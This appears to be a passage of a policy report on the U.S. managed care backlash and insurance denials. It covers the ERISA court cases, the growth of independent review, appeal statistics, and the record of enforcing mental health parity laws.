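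The claim changed between versions. *The Managed Care Backlash on Health Care Costs* (Pinkovskiy, 2012) had put the effect at 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. The published article, *The impact of the managed care backlash on health care spending* (Pinkovskiy, 2020), uses county data and concentrates on hospital spending. Each law raised the growth rate of hospital spending, as a share of local income, by 1.4 percentage points more in counties with the most managed care than in those with the least, enough to explain over 90 percent of the national speedup in hospital spending after 2000. The county comparison is more convincing because it covers many more places, but hospitals account for only about a third of health spending. The evidence that the backlash raised spending is fairly good, but the estimate of 2 percent of GDP is much less certain.

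### What patients got for the money

The 2014 paper found little sign that the extra spending made people healthier on average. Deaths among people under 65 were about 5 percent higher than the model predicted without the backlash, a difference just short of statistical significance. The share of people reporting poor health fell by 0.09 percentage points. The share who had left a job because of their health fell by about 8 percent, also just short of significance. The last two results suggest that the backlash may have helped people with chronic illnesses, the group that studies of HMOs had most often found to be at risk.

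The 2020 version detected no effect on deaths, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a reduction large enough to justify the extra spending, by the values economists usually put on a life saved. Managed care may therefore have saved money without doing harm, or the backlash may have been worth its cost.

Death rates are also a poor measure of whether the laws worked, because patients wanted to keep their doctors and avoid arguing with insurers while they were ill. Highfill (2017), a doctoral dissertation, examined how managed care members rated their care in states with few, a moderate number or many backlash laws. It found no sign of benefit in any group of states between 1996 and 2000. Between 2000 and 2004, members in states with moderate regulation reported greater improvements in access to care and in confidence in their provider than members in states with little regulation.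 Access improved about as much in the most heavily regulated states, so a moderate number of laws seems to have helped patients as much as a larger number.

### Looser networks, higher bills and more prior authorization

Insurers responded to the backlash by selling plans that restricted patients less. *Trends in Managed Care Cost Containment* (Dugan, 2015) describes people leaving managed care plans rapidly between 1998 and 2003. The share of the population in HMOs fell from 30 percent in 1999 to 23 percent in 2005. Pinkovskiy's model predicts that it would have reached 34 percent in 2005 without the political response. Many people moved to preferred provider organizations (PPOs), which negotiate discounts with a network of doctors but also pay part of the cost of seeing doctors outside it.

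Employers still wanted to limit their costs. Levey (2024), in *Rage has long shadowed American health care. It's rarely produced big change*, reports that many turned to high-deductible plans, under which a patient may have to pay thousands of dollars a year before coverage begins. The backlash thus led employers to replace some restrictions, which doctors could contest, with higher charges to patients. Those deductibles have since helped drive tens of millions of people into debt. As the RAND experiment had shown for psychotherapy, charging patients more mainly stops them from starting treatment, whether or not they need it.

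Insurers also came to rely more on prior authorization. After the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, Drew Altman, the president of KFF, wrote that people had resented HMOs for narrow networks and gatekeepers, but now resent PPOs for prior authorization and denials. He thought prior authorization had become stricter as insurers hired outside firms to do it, now with help from AI, but acknowledged that there is little data on the change. Outpatient psychotherapy is an exception, since by 2010 most insurers had stopped requiring approval to begin it.

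Altman also defended some form of review, because a largely for-profit health system with no limits would be very expensive. Traditional Medicare uses little utilization review but pays doctors and hospitals much less than private insurers do. Altman doubted that doctors would accept lower fees in return for fewer reviews.

### Recent polls on denials and AI

The killing of the executive, Brian Thompson, led many people to express anger at insurers on social media. Opinion polls show mixed feelings, closer to those of 1997. In December 2025, 82 percent of adults were satisfied with their health insurance overall, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Are Happy With Health Insurance, Poll Finds* (2025). But in a July 2025 poll by KFF (2025), 73 percent called denials and delays by insurers a major problem, including 57 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of Democrats.

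Estimates of how many people have had care denied or delayed vary widely. In the December poll, 24 percent of adults said it had happened to them in the past two years. In January, KFF (2026) put the figure at 47 percent of insured adults, up from 29 percent in its July poll. Insurers' behavior is unlikely to have changed that much in six months. The July figure included only people who remembered needing prior authorization, while the January questions covered any denial or delay of doctor-prescribed care. KFF notes that patients report more denials and delays than insurers record, perhaps because patients count requests that the insurer first refused and later approved.

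The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2025) found that 21 percent of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. Among those refused before treatment, 41 percent said the refusal delayed care and 28 percent said a health problem got worse. These are patients' own judgments, and the survey could not establish whether the care was necessary. Still, many people now describe refusals that have already happened, whereas the complaints of 1997 were largely about what a plan might do.

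Political pressure has grown since the killing, but as in the 1990s, public anger has not produced a broad federal law. In June 2025 dozens of insurers promised the government they would require prior authorization less often and decide requests faster. Six in ten adults in KFF's July poll doubted the insurers would follow through in a way that made a difference. A House subcommittee questioned the heads of several large insurers in January 2026, as CAP Today reported. Senators from both parties also introduced a bill to stop companies from owning both insurers and medical practices, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurers are under siege heading into 2027* (2026).

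Insurers answer that prior authorization keeps care safe and affordable. Axios' *Health insurers point fingers over affordability woes* (2026) describes a campaign to blame hospitals and drugmakers for high costs. In an April 2026 KFF poll, nearly half of adults said insurers' first priority should be lowering what patients pay, while 22 percent chose ending prior authorization, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *64% of Americans worry about healthcare costs* (2026). A law that restricted review but raised premiums or deductibles could therefore be unpopular.

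Public support for AI in health insurance varies with the question asked. YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance* reports a March 2025 survey of 1,181 insured adults, in which 30 percent trusted AI to evaluate and approve claims and 55 percent distrusted it. More people, 43 percent, trusted AI to suggest preventive care. But TechTarget reported on a survey connected with Zyter|TruCare, a company that sells software to health plans, in which 65 percent liked their plan's use of AI for tasks such as claims processing and prior authorization. The two results are compatible if people want quick approvals but do not want software to refuse them treatment. In Verasight's *Faster claims approval is what Americans want most from health insurers* (2026), 44 percent put faster approval of claims and treatments among the most useful things an insurer could offer besides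 lower costs.

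## How appeals, courts and professional bodies checked managed care

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for care can ask the insurer to reconsider, take the case to an independent reviewer, or sue. Since the 1980s, courts and legislatures have given people with employer coverage a right to independent review but almost no way to recover damages if a refusal injures them. The institutions that changed how insurers treated all patients were mostly different from those that helped individual patients.

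### Who answers for a discharge

In January 1977 a surgeon in Van Nuys, California, replaced part of Lois Wickline's main artery. Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program, had approved ten days in the hospital. After two further operations, her surgeon asked for eight more days, mainly to watch for clots and infection. A Medi-Cal nurse thought this was too many but had no authority to cut the request, so she phoned one of the program's doctors. That doctor, a general surgeon, had not yet seen the form and approved only four days. Wickline went home when the four days ran out. Nine days later she returned with a clot and an infected wound, and her surgeon had to amputate her leg.

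A jury awarded Wickline $500,000 from the state in 1982 for the loss of her leg, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Rule on Claim That State Forced Amputation*. The California Court of Appeal reversed the award in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986). Her surgeon testified that four more days in the hospital would have saved the leg, but another of her doctors disagreed. The judges put most weight on the fact that all three of her doctors knew they could phone Medi-Cal to ask for more time, and none did. They ruled that a physician who "complies without protest" with a payer's limit remains responsible for the patient. They added that payers could be liable for badly designed or badly run cost controls, for example if they arbitrarily ignored appeals.

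The ruling gave doctors a reason to appeal, and it gave payers a defense when doctors did not. If a patient needs five more days and the psychiatrist accepts two because arguing takes too long, the psychiatrist also accepts legal responsibility for the discharge.

Another California court went further in 1990, in *Wilson v. Blue Cross*. A man was in the hospital with depression and drug dependence, and his doctor wanted to keep him for three to four weeks. The insurer stopped paying after about ten days, and he killed himself within a month of leaving. The court allowed a suit against the company that had reviewed his stay. California was still the only state to have explicitly allowed such a suit when the Fifth Circuit decided *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc* (1992), according to that opinion. Neither California case involved ERISA, the federal law that governs most employer plans.

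### How ERISA limits what patients can recover

ERISA preempts, or displaces, state law in two ways. One clause overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. Another section lists the suits that plan members may bring. In Pilot Life (1987), a worker sued for damages under state law after an insurer had repeatedly stopped and restarted his disability benefits. The Supreme Court held that Congress meant ERISA's list of suits to be complete. It reasoned that Congress had balanced fair handling of claims against the need to encourage employers to offer benefits, and that extra state remedies would upset that balance.

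In *Corcoran*, the court applied this reasoning to utilization review. Florence Corcoran, a telephone company employee in Louisiana, had a high-risk pregnancy in 1989, and her obstetrician ordered her into the hospital so that staff could monitor the fetus around the clock. United HealthCare, which reviewed hospital stays for her employer, instead approved ten hours a day of home nursing. The fetus died while no nurse was on duty.

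United argued that it had only decided what the plan would pay for, while the Corcorans argued that it had made a medical decision. The Fifth Circuit concluded that United had done both. The judges recognized that refusing payment in advance influences treatment far more than refusing a bill afterward, because few patients will go ahead with care they may have to pay for themselves. But they held that ERISA barred the suit, because United had made its medical decision while deciding on benefits. They acknowledged that this left a gap in a law intended to protect workers.

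In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), a patient challenged an HMO's financial incentive to limit care. A doctor at the physician-owned HMO found an inflamed mass in Cynthia Herdrich's abdomen and had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at one of the HMO's own facilities, more than 50 miles away. Her appendix burst during the wait. She won $35,000 for malpractice, but she also argued that paying doctors the profit from limiting care violated ERISA's duty of loyalty to members. The Court unanimously rejected that argument. It reasoned that every HMO rewards rationing in some way, that rationing makes burst appendixes more likely and unnecessary operations less likely, and that Congress should decide how much of that risk is acceptable. It described doctors' professional obligations as the check on the incentive.

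LSU Law's *Supreme Court Rules on Suing MCOs Under ERISA* suggested that the *Pegram* decision might make managed care companies much easier to sue in state court. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out such suits for most refusals of coverage. Texas had passed a law making insurers liable for careless treatment decisions. Juan Davila sued under it after Aetna refused to pay for the arthritis drug Vioxx and he had a severe reaction to another drug. Ruby Calad sued after a Cigna nurse refused to extend her hospital stay following surgery and she had to return with complications. The justices unanimously held that ERISA barred both suits. *Pegram* did not apply, because it concerned a doctor who both treated the patient and decided on coverage, while Aetna and Cigna had only decided on coverage.

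Suppose an employer plan refuses to pay for five more days in a psychiatric hospital at $2,000 a day. The patient goes home and is permanently injured in a suicide attempt. She sues the insurer in state court for negligence. Davila bars her claim if she could at some point have sued under ERISA for the hospital days and if the insurer's only duty to her came from the plan. Both are true here, so the insurer can move the case to federal court, where the claim fails.

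ERISA then lets her sue for the benefit the plan owed her. She could have recovered $10,000 if she had stayed and paid, but she went home, so she has no bill to recover. If the plan gives the insurer discretion to interpret its terms, as many do, the judge decides only whether the refusal was reasonable, not whether it was right. ERISA also allows "appropriate equitable relief", but the Supreme Court held in 1993 that this covers remedies such as injunctions, not compensation for injury.

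The justices pointed out in Davila that the patients could have paid for the care themselves and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge to order coverage right away. Many people in a psychiatric crisis cannot realistically pay up front or find a lawyer within days. Justice Ginsburg agreed that precedent required the result but called the law unjust and urged Congress or the Court to reconsider it.

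### What this does to an insurer's incentives

Suppose refusing a $10,000 hospital stay carries a 2 percent chance of an injury that does $1 million in harm, so the expected harm is $20,000. An insurer that had to pay for all such harm would lose $10,000 on average by refusing, so it would approve the stay. Under ERISA, it saves $10,000 by refusing unless the patient contests the refusal and wins. It then pays roughly what it originally owed, though a judge may add her legal fees.

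Real liability would be much less precise. Many injured patients never sue, juries make mistakes, and an insurer afraid of lawsuits might approve useless hospital days along with necessary ones. The Fifth Circuit accepted in Corcoran that liability might deter poor medical decisions. But it worried that complying with different standards in each state would make review more expensive, and that plans would then drop review or have less money for benefits. The judges did not have to answer the empirical question of which effect would be larger. State liability still applies to some insurance, including policies people buy for themselves and plans for state and local government employees.

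Federal appeals courts disagree about whether ERISA allows another remedy, the surcharge, which is an order that a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in members' interests) pay for losses caused by its own wrongdoing. Five have allowed it to some degree and two have not, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Seeks Government View in Ruby Tuesday Benefits Suit* (2026). In August 2026 the federal government told the Supreme Court that a lower court had been wrong to rule out surcharges in a case about executives' retirement plans, but it advised the justices not to take the case, according to Mealey's *Government To High Court* (2026). Within days, lawyers in another ERISA appeal cited the government's position in their *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

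Insurers that decide claims are generally fiduciaries, so a patient could in principle ask for a surcharge. She would have to show that the insurer breached its duty, which is harder than showing that it misjudged her condition. It is also unclear whether judges would extend the remedy to physical injury.

Courts have more power over insurers' future conduct than over past claims. In the Wit case, a judge could order United to use accurate coverage criteria for five years, but the patients may never have their old claims reprocessed.

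### How independent review spread

In an internal appeal, the insurer reconsiders its refusal, usually with a different reviewer. ERISA has always required employer plans to offer a "full and fair review" of this kind. In an external review, a clinician with no ties to the insurer decides whether the care is necessary, and the insurer must accept the decision. A patient who wins gets the treatment or payment for it, but no damages.

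States created external review, but it was initially unclear whether they could apply it to employer coverage. In *Corporate Health v. Texas Dep't of Ins* (2000), the Fifth Circuit held that ERISA preempted Texas's version, and the state asked for a rehearing. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Rush Prudential HMO, Inc. v. Moran* (2002), upholding Illinois's external review law by five votes to four as a regulation of insurance. Debra Moran had severe arm and shoulder pain, and her HMO refused to pay for surgery by a specialist outside its network. She had the operation anyway, at a cost of $95,000, according to California Healthline's *Supreme Court Upholds State Laws Allowing Independent Reviews of HMO Decisions*. An independent specialist appointed under the Illinois law sided with her.

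According to ThinkAdvisor's *AAHP Reacts to Moran Ruling* (2002), the health plans' trade association complained that the ruling made a uniform national review process harder to achieve. The complaint had merit because about 40 states had review laws by then, their rules differed, and none covered self-insured plans. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 largely closed that gap by requiring external review in nearly all new private plans, including self-insured ones. A patient generally has four months to request a review after losing an internal appeal. The reviewer then has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. In Medicare Advantage, a plan that upholds its own refusal of care must automatically send the case to an outside reviewer.

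### How often patients appeal

The best public figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million of 451 million in-network claims. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about three in a thousand. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials, although its published counts work out to 63 percent. At least 5,881 cases went to external review. The government withholds small numbers, so KFF could not calculate how many of those patients won.

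Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. KFF found that patients or their clinicians appealed about 12 percent of such refusals in 2023.

| Coverage | Refusals counted | Share refused | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | In-network claims, after treatment | 19% | 0.3% | 34–37% |
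| Medicare Advantage | Requests for prior authorization | Nearly 8% (2024) | About 12% (2023) | About 82%, at least in part (2023) |
| Employer plans | No comparable national figures | – | – | – |

The first two rows are not directly comparable. When an insurer refuses a claim after treatment, the patient has already had the care and is disputing the bill, while a refused prior authorization can mean going without care. Many claims are also refused over paperwork. Administrative problems made up 25 percent of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for refusing claims, and medical necessity only 5 percent, though another 36 percent fell under "other".

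The gap in the last row matters most, because employers insure more working-age people than anyone else. The Affordable Care Act requires employer plans to report refusals too, but the government has not put that requirement into effect. Connecticut and Vermont publish some figures that include employer coverage, but state reporting laws do not apply to self-insured plans. HealthCare.gov insurers report mental health and addiction care separately only for refusals based on medical necessity. KFF expects them to start reporting this care separately for all claims received and refused when they apply to sell plans for 2027.

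Many patients do not know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent expert after a refusal, and 51 percent were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34 percent believed they had this right.

### Why successful appeals reveal little about other refusals

The high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage does not prove that most refusals are wrong, as critics often claim, because it also depends on which patients appeal. Two insurers could each refuse 1,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and reverse 80 of them, even if one had made 100 mistakes and the other 800. This could happen if most of the patients who appealed to the first insurer were those with the strongest cases, while chance determined who appealed to the second.

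If patients appeal 12 percent of refusals and win 82 percent of those appeals, the known mistakes amount to about 10 percent of all refusals. The true share could be anywhere from 10 percent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to 98 percent, if every one was a mistake. For HealthCare.gov plans, where almost nobody appeals, the range is about 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent. These ranges assume that appeals always reach the right answer, but a doctor may win by sending records that the first reviewer never had, in which case the refusal was reasonable at the time.

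A better method is to check a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this in a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage. Reviewers examined 250 refusals of prior authorization from one week in June 2019 and concluded that 13 percent of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is much lower than the success rate of appeals suggests, but at 4.1 million refusals a year it would mean more than 500,000 wrongly refused requests. No comparable audit exists for mental health care in employer plans.

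Appeals need to be fast as well as accurate. According to a complaint described in Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials*, Carol Clemens was in a nursing facility recovering from a life-threatening collapse in December 2023 when her Medicare Advantage plan stopped paying. She appealed, and the insurer refused again a day later. She went home on January 3 and three days later had a fall that caused severe bleeding in her brain. She is now among those suing UnitedHealth over its use of an algorithm. If her account is right, the insurer decided her appeal quickly enough to help her but repeated its mistake. A later win would have covered the bill but come too late to prevent the fall.

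### Accreditation and published measures

Private accreditation bodies could change an insurer's procedures for all its members at once. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) began accrediting health plans in the early 1990s, and another body, now called URAC, began accrediting companies that did utilization review. Both set deadlines for decisions and required suitably qualified clinicians to make refusals based on medical necessity. Insurers sought accreditation because many large employers and some states demanded it.

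NCQA also publishes measures of plans' performance, including the share of patients discharged after psychiatric hospital stays who see a mental health clinician within 7 days and within 30 days. This measure gives an insurer that shortens stays a reason to arrange care afterward. It addresses a real problem, since more disabled patients had gone without follow-up care under the Massachusetts Medicaid carve-out. But it counts appointments, which are easier to measure than recovery, and a plan can do well on it while refusing hospital days that patients need. Accreditors also paid more attention to whether a company followed its criteria than to whether the criteria were too strict. Accreditation therefore probably made review more orderly but did little to weaken the motive to refuse care.

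### Lawsuits by doctors

Doctors had more success in court than patients did. Around 2000, physicians and medical societies sued most of the largest insurers, and a federal court in Miami combined the cases. The doctors alleged that the companies had conspired to underpay them, partly by using software that automatically changed billing codes to lower-paying ones or merged several services into one. In 2002 the judge let doctors sue as a nationwide class but refused to let patients do the same.

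ERISA, which blocked Davila's suit, did not block the doctors' because it displaces only state law and they sued under a federal racketeering law. Their claims also suited a class action better than patients' claims did, since the same software had processed all the doctors' bills, while patients had different plans and illnesses.

Aetna settled in 2003, agreeing to pay $100 million to doctors and $20 million for a new foundation, plus legal fees. Cigna and several others followed. The companies agreed to disclose more of their payment rules, to let outsiders resolve billing disputes, and to define medical necessity by generally accepted standards of medical practice. The last promise could also help patients, because it limited an insurer's freedom to write a stricter definition. But the commitments ran for only a few years, and the money went to doctors. UnitedHealth did not settle, and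 it won its case in 2006 when the judge found too little evidence of a conspiracy.

### Employers and the press

Unlike patients, employers can change the contract. After the backlash, they moved millions of workers into looser plans, which changed insurers' conduct more than any court decision of the period. But they were responding to workers' complaints about access to doctors, in a tight labor market. On less visible matters, employers often wanted the restrictions. Florence Corcoran's employer had hired United to review hospital stays, and its plan cut benefits by 20 percent for the rest of the year for members who did not follow United's decisions. When the employer was separately deciding whether to pay her disability benefits, an obstetrician it consulted warned that it would run a "considerable risk" by rejecting her doctor's advice, but it still refused to pay them.

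Reporters can find patterns that no single patient sees, though they cannot order insurers to pay claims. In 2023 the health news site STAT published a series on Medicare Advantage insurers' use of algorithms to end coverage. Ziegler recounts that more than fifty members of Congress later asked Medicare officials for closer oversight. A Senate subcommittee investigated the three largest insurers in the program and concluded in 2024 that the government needed to do more. In Texas in the early 1990s, press attention also prompted hearings and inquiries. In both cases, any change in insurers' conduct then depended on whether regulators or lawmakers acted.

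## Parity laws and the record of their enforcement

A parity law lets a regulator make a plan drop a restriction for all its members, whereas a patient's successful appeal gets one claim paid. Congress passed parity laws in 1996 and 2008, which largely ended the separate dollar ceilings and visit limits that insurers had put on mental health care. The laws have had less effect on prior authorization, medical necessity criteria and networks with too few therapists.

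### From dollar limits to written comparisons

The Mental Health Parity Act of 1996 dealt only with annual and lifetime dollar limits. A plan that paid up to $1 million for a member's medical care could no longer stop at $50,000 for mental illness. It could still cover fewer visits or hospital days for mental illness, or charge patients more for each visit. When GAO surveyed employers a few years later, 87 percent of those that complied had at least one other restriction tighter for mental health care than for medical care.

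The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 extended parity to copayments, deductibles, visit limits and addiction treatment. An employer that covers mental health care must cover it on equal terms, but the act does not require employers to cover it. The act also applies to nonquantitative treatment limits, restrictions not expressed as a number, such as prior authorization or the rules for admitting therapists to a network. A final federal rule in 2013 set out how to test both kinds of limit.

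Regulators test numerical limits by comparing benefits within six classes, such as in-network outpatient care. A plan may put a type of limit on mental health care only if that type of limit also applies to at least two-thirds of medical spending in the same class. Suppose a plan expects to spend $10 million on in-network outpatient medical care, and patients owe a copayment for $9 million of it. The plan can then charge a copayment for psychotherapy. If the copayment is $25 for $6 million of that care and $50 for the other $3 million, the plan can't charge more than $25 for therapy, because the $25 copayment applies to more than half of the $9 million. If the plan limits visits only for chiropractors, who account for $1 million, it can't limit therapy visits.

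Nonquantitative treatment limits have no such formula, and for years plans did not have to write down why they thought theirs complied. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring plans to prepare a written comparison for each of these limits and give it to regulators on request. The requirement took effect in February 2021.

### Comparing psychotherapy with physical therapy

Under the 2013 rule, a plan must use comparable "processes, strategies, evidentiary standards, and other factors" for mental health and medical care. It must also apply them no more stringently to mental health care than to medical care, both as written and in practice. The table describes an invented plan that requires prior authorization for physical therapy and psychotherapy, both in-network outpatient care.

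| | Physical therapy | Psychotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan's stated reason for requiring approval | Cost per member rose more than 10% last year | Same |
| Actual rise last year | 14% | 6% |
| Who decides, and how fast | Software, the same day | A reviewer, within five days |
| Visits per approval | 12 | 6 |

The plan gives the same reason for requiring approval of both treatments, but its own rule doesn't call for approval of psychotherapy, so the plan fails the test. Suppose the cost of psychotherapy had also risen 14 percent. The plan would then have a comparable reason to require approval, but it would still have to justify the slower decisions and shorter approvals. It might show that it bases the length of each approval on published evidence about how quickly patients improve, and that it uses the same kind of evidence for physical therapy. If it can't, it is applying the limit more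 stringently to psychotherapy.

Approving fewer visits at a time can reduce care even if reviewers refuse the same share of requests. A patient who needs 24 visits must get two approvals for physical therapy but four for psychotherapy. If the plan refuses 5 percent of requests of each kind at random, about 90 percent of physical therapy patients get all their visits, compared with 81 percent of psychotherapy patients.

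Labor Department guidance from September 2026 treats certain differences between mental health and medical coverage as warning signs. These include longer waits for approval, shorter approval periods, and manual review of mental health requests when software handles medical ones, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus*. Some plans have responded to past investigations by extending their automated systems to mental health care, which helps patients if the software mainly speeds up approvals.

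The test has two limitations. It only compares the two kinds of care, so the invented plan could comply by making physical therapy as hard to get as psychotherapy. It also concerns how a plan makes its rules more than what happens to patients. If the plan refused 15 percent of requests for psychotherapy and 5 percent for physical therapy, regulators applying the 2013 rule would have reason to look closer, but the gap alone would not prove a violation.

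### What happened to use and costs

Opponents of parity expected it to raise costs sharply. An early large test came in 2001, when the government required federal employees' health plans to offer parity for in-network mental health care. It encouraged the plans to control costs by managing care instead of limiting visits. *Behavioral Health Insurance Parity for Federal Employees* (Goldman et al., 2006) compared seven of these plans with similar plans that had no parity requirement.

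More federal employees used mental health or addiction treatment after the change, but use rose about as much in the comparison plans. Relative to those plans, the share of members in treatment changed significantly in only two of the seven federal plans, rising 0.78 percentage points in one and falling 0.96 points in the other. Spending per person treated changed significantly in only three, falling by $69 to $202. Patients' out-of-pocket costs fell significantly in five.

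The 2008 act had similar effects in carve-outs. Ettner and colleagues (2016) studied 1.8 million adults in about 10,000 carve-out plans run by Optum, a UnitedHealth company, from 2008 to 2013. They found little evidence that the act increased use of treatment, and somewhat stronger evidence that it shifted costs from patients to plans. In both studies, parity mainly protected people in treatment from large bills, which was a smaller benefit than advocates had hoped for but cost much less than opponents had feared.

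Insurers had worried most about out-of-network care, because they have less control over clinicians they have no contract with. The 2008 act required equal coverage for this care too, unlike the earlier rule for federal employees. *Was federal parity associated with changes in out-of-network mental health care use* (Busch, McGinty and colleagues, 2017) followed 698,680 adults in self-insured plans from 2007 to 2012. All of them used mental health care at some point, and none were in carve-outs.

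The share of patients who went out of network in a given month fell from 18 to 12 percent over the six years, including a sudden drop of about 3 percentage points when parity took effect in January 2010. Those who still went made slightly more visits, an extra 0.12 a month. Spending on them jumped by $49 a month but then grew more slowly than before, by $1.34 less each month. At that rate it would take

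$49.10 ÷ $1.34 ≈ 37 months

for spending to return to its earlier path, and by the end of 2012 it had roughly done so.

Parity applied nationwide, so there was no unaffected group to compare. Busch and colleagues instead checked out-of-network treatment for diabetes, which parity should not have affected, and found no similar drop. They suggest that insurers may have steered patients toward in-network clinicians. In a survey they cite, 80 percent of plans reported expanding their mental health networks in the first year of parity. But the study counted only people with insurance claims for mental health care, so it would miss anyone who gave up after failing to find an in-network therapist, or who paid cash and never filed a claim.

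### Why management and thin networks remained

Numerical limits were the easiest to remove because a regulator can find them, such as a 20-visit limit, by reading a plan's benefits booklet. To find out whether reviewers are stricter with psychotherapists than with physical therapists, the regulator needs records of requests, decisions, waiting times and criteria, and someone who can interpret them.

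Visit limits and reviews are also both ways for a plan to limit spending on treatment, so a plan that can no longer stop paying after 20 visits has more reason to ask at visit 15 whether the patient still needs treatment. In 2010, the year the act took effect for most plans, three-quarters of insurance products still required approval to continue outpatient treatment. Defenders of carve-outs had promised that case-by-case review would replace crude limits, and the study of federal employees supports them on cost, though it could not show whether the care that reviewers refused was unnecessary.

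Federal regulators recently found that some plans still reviewed psychiatric hospital stays earlier or more often than comparable medical stays, and approved fewer days at a time, according to Crowell & Moring's *Tri-Agencies Release Fourth Mental Health Parity Report to Congress* (2026). These plans were not a random sample, so the findings do not show how common these practices are.

Networks are even harder to regulate. Four years after federal employees got parity, a study described by Busch and colleagues found that most mental health clinicians around Washington, DC, did not belong to any managed care network. More recently, RTI International, a research institute, estimated that insured people were nearly four times as likely to go out of network for mental health care as for physical care, Healthcare Dive reported.

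Low fees are one likely reason some therapists stay out of insurance networks. The Kennedy Forum found that four large networks paid 16 to 59 percent less for mental health and addiction treatment than for physical health care, according to *Trump administration takes on mental health parity* (Bettelheim, 2026). Clinicians who can fill their schedules with patients who pay cash have little reason to accept such fees. But a shortage of therapists also limits how far insurers can expand their networks, and 154 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals. Higher fees would bring some existing therapists into networks quickly but would increase the total number only slowly. In the meantime, some of the extra money would go to therapists who would have treated the same patients anyway.

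### Who can enforce parity

Responsibility depends on the type of coverage.

| Coverage | Who enforces federal parity | Main powers or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer plans | Labor Department | Can investigate, seek corrections and name violators, but can't fine them for parity violations |
| Insurers selling policies | State insurance departments, or the federal government if a state does not enforce the law | Can fine insurers |
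| Self-insured plans for state and local government workers | Department of Health and Human Services | Can fine plans |
| Medicaid managed care | States, under federal oversight | States can enforce their contracts with plans |
| Medicare Advantage | Nobody | Federal parity law does not apply |

The last row leaves out tens of millions of people, as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services confirmed in answers to the news site ProPublica (CMS, 2024). A Medicare Advantage plan must follow Medicare's coverage rules, but it doesn't have to show that it treats psychiatric and medical care alike.

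A less obvious gap in the first row is that ERISA bars the Labor Department from enforcing parity directly against an insurer, even one whose policy covers an employer's workers. The department can act against the employer's plan, but employers often know little about how the company they hired reviews claims.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *EBSA Faced Challenges Enforcing Compliance with Mental Health Parity Laws and Requirements* (2025) describes a claims processor that automatically refused to pay for drug tests for people with an addiction diagnosis, while it paid for other people's tests. The department found the practice in one self-insured plan in January 2020. The company fixed the problem for that plan but refused to do so for its 30 other clients, saying the employers were responsible for their own compliance. Most of those employers had not known about the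 practice.

The department couldn't cite the company, so it requested written comparisons from all 30 plans and got the employers to press for a change. The work took more than 20 investigators, 2,100 hours and 33 months, while over 170,000 people remained in plans that were probably breaking the law. The department can sue a claims company that counts as a fiduciary, but officials told the inspector general that some companies try hard to avoid that status. The department can sometimes get results through self-insured plans, as it did in its 2021 settlement with United over an algorithm that flagged therapy patients.

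The Treasury Department can tax an employer $100 a day for each person affected by a violation. If a violation affected 1,000 people, the tax would come to $36.5 million a year. The Labor Department had never referred a case for this tax. Officials pointed out that the tax would fall on the employer even if its insurer was at fault, and that an employer facing such a large bill might stop covering mental health care. Because officials consider the tax too harsh to use, it probably deters few employers.

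### What regulators found

Regulators began requesting written comparisons in 2021. According to the *2024 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury, 2025), every comparison covered by the two previous reports was insufficient when first submitted. This is limited evidence of harm to patients, because a plan can treat patients equally and still explain its restrictions badly. Labor Department officials told the inspector general that an incomplete comparison does not necessarily mean anyone lost access to care. The instructions may also have been unclear, given that every first submission fell short. But the plans had to justify restrictions they were already using, and many evidently had no written justification ready.

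The table shows the letters that the two main federal agencies sent. The last two columns cover two years.

| | Labor, Aug. 2022–July 2023 | CMS, Sept. 2022–July 2023 | Labor, Aug. 2023–July 2025 | CMS, Aug. 2023–July 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters requesting comparisons | 17 | 22 | 42 | 43 |
| Letters finding comparisons insufficient | 45 | 10 | 14 | 62 |
| Initial findings of a violation | 13 | 19 | 25 | 9 |
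| Final findings of a violation | None listed | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The Labor Department oversees about 2 million plans subject to the act, so it is very unlikely to ask any one of them for a comparison. But a single investigation can change many plans if it persuades a company that runs them to drop a restriction. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOL Signals Continued MHPAEA Enforcement Amid Rulemaking Reset* reports that, by the department's own count, corrections affected more than 18 million people in over 39,000 plans in the two years to July 2025. The count does not show how many of those people needed the care in question. The Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury describe an earlier case in which a company reprocessed 3,000 claims, worth nearly $2 million in all, that it had refused under an exclusion for drug tests.

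Investigations are also slow. In the 81 comparisons the inspector general examined, the department took 13 months on average to decide whether to issue a final finding. The five final findings took between 8 months and 3 years. The department never got a reply to its requests for missing information on 267 of the restrictions. Its frontline staff, who enforce all of ERISA, fell from 404 to 326 between 2018 and 2024, and temporary funding that supported more than a third of the remaining staff has since ended.

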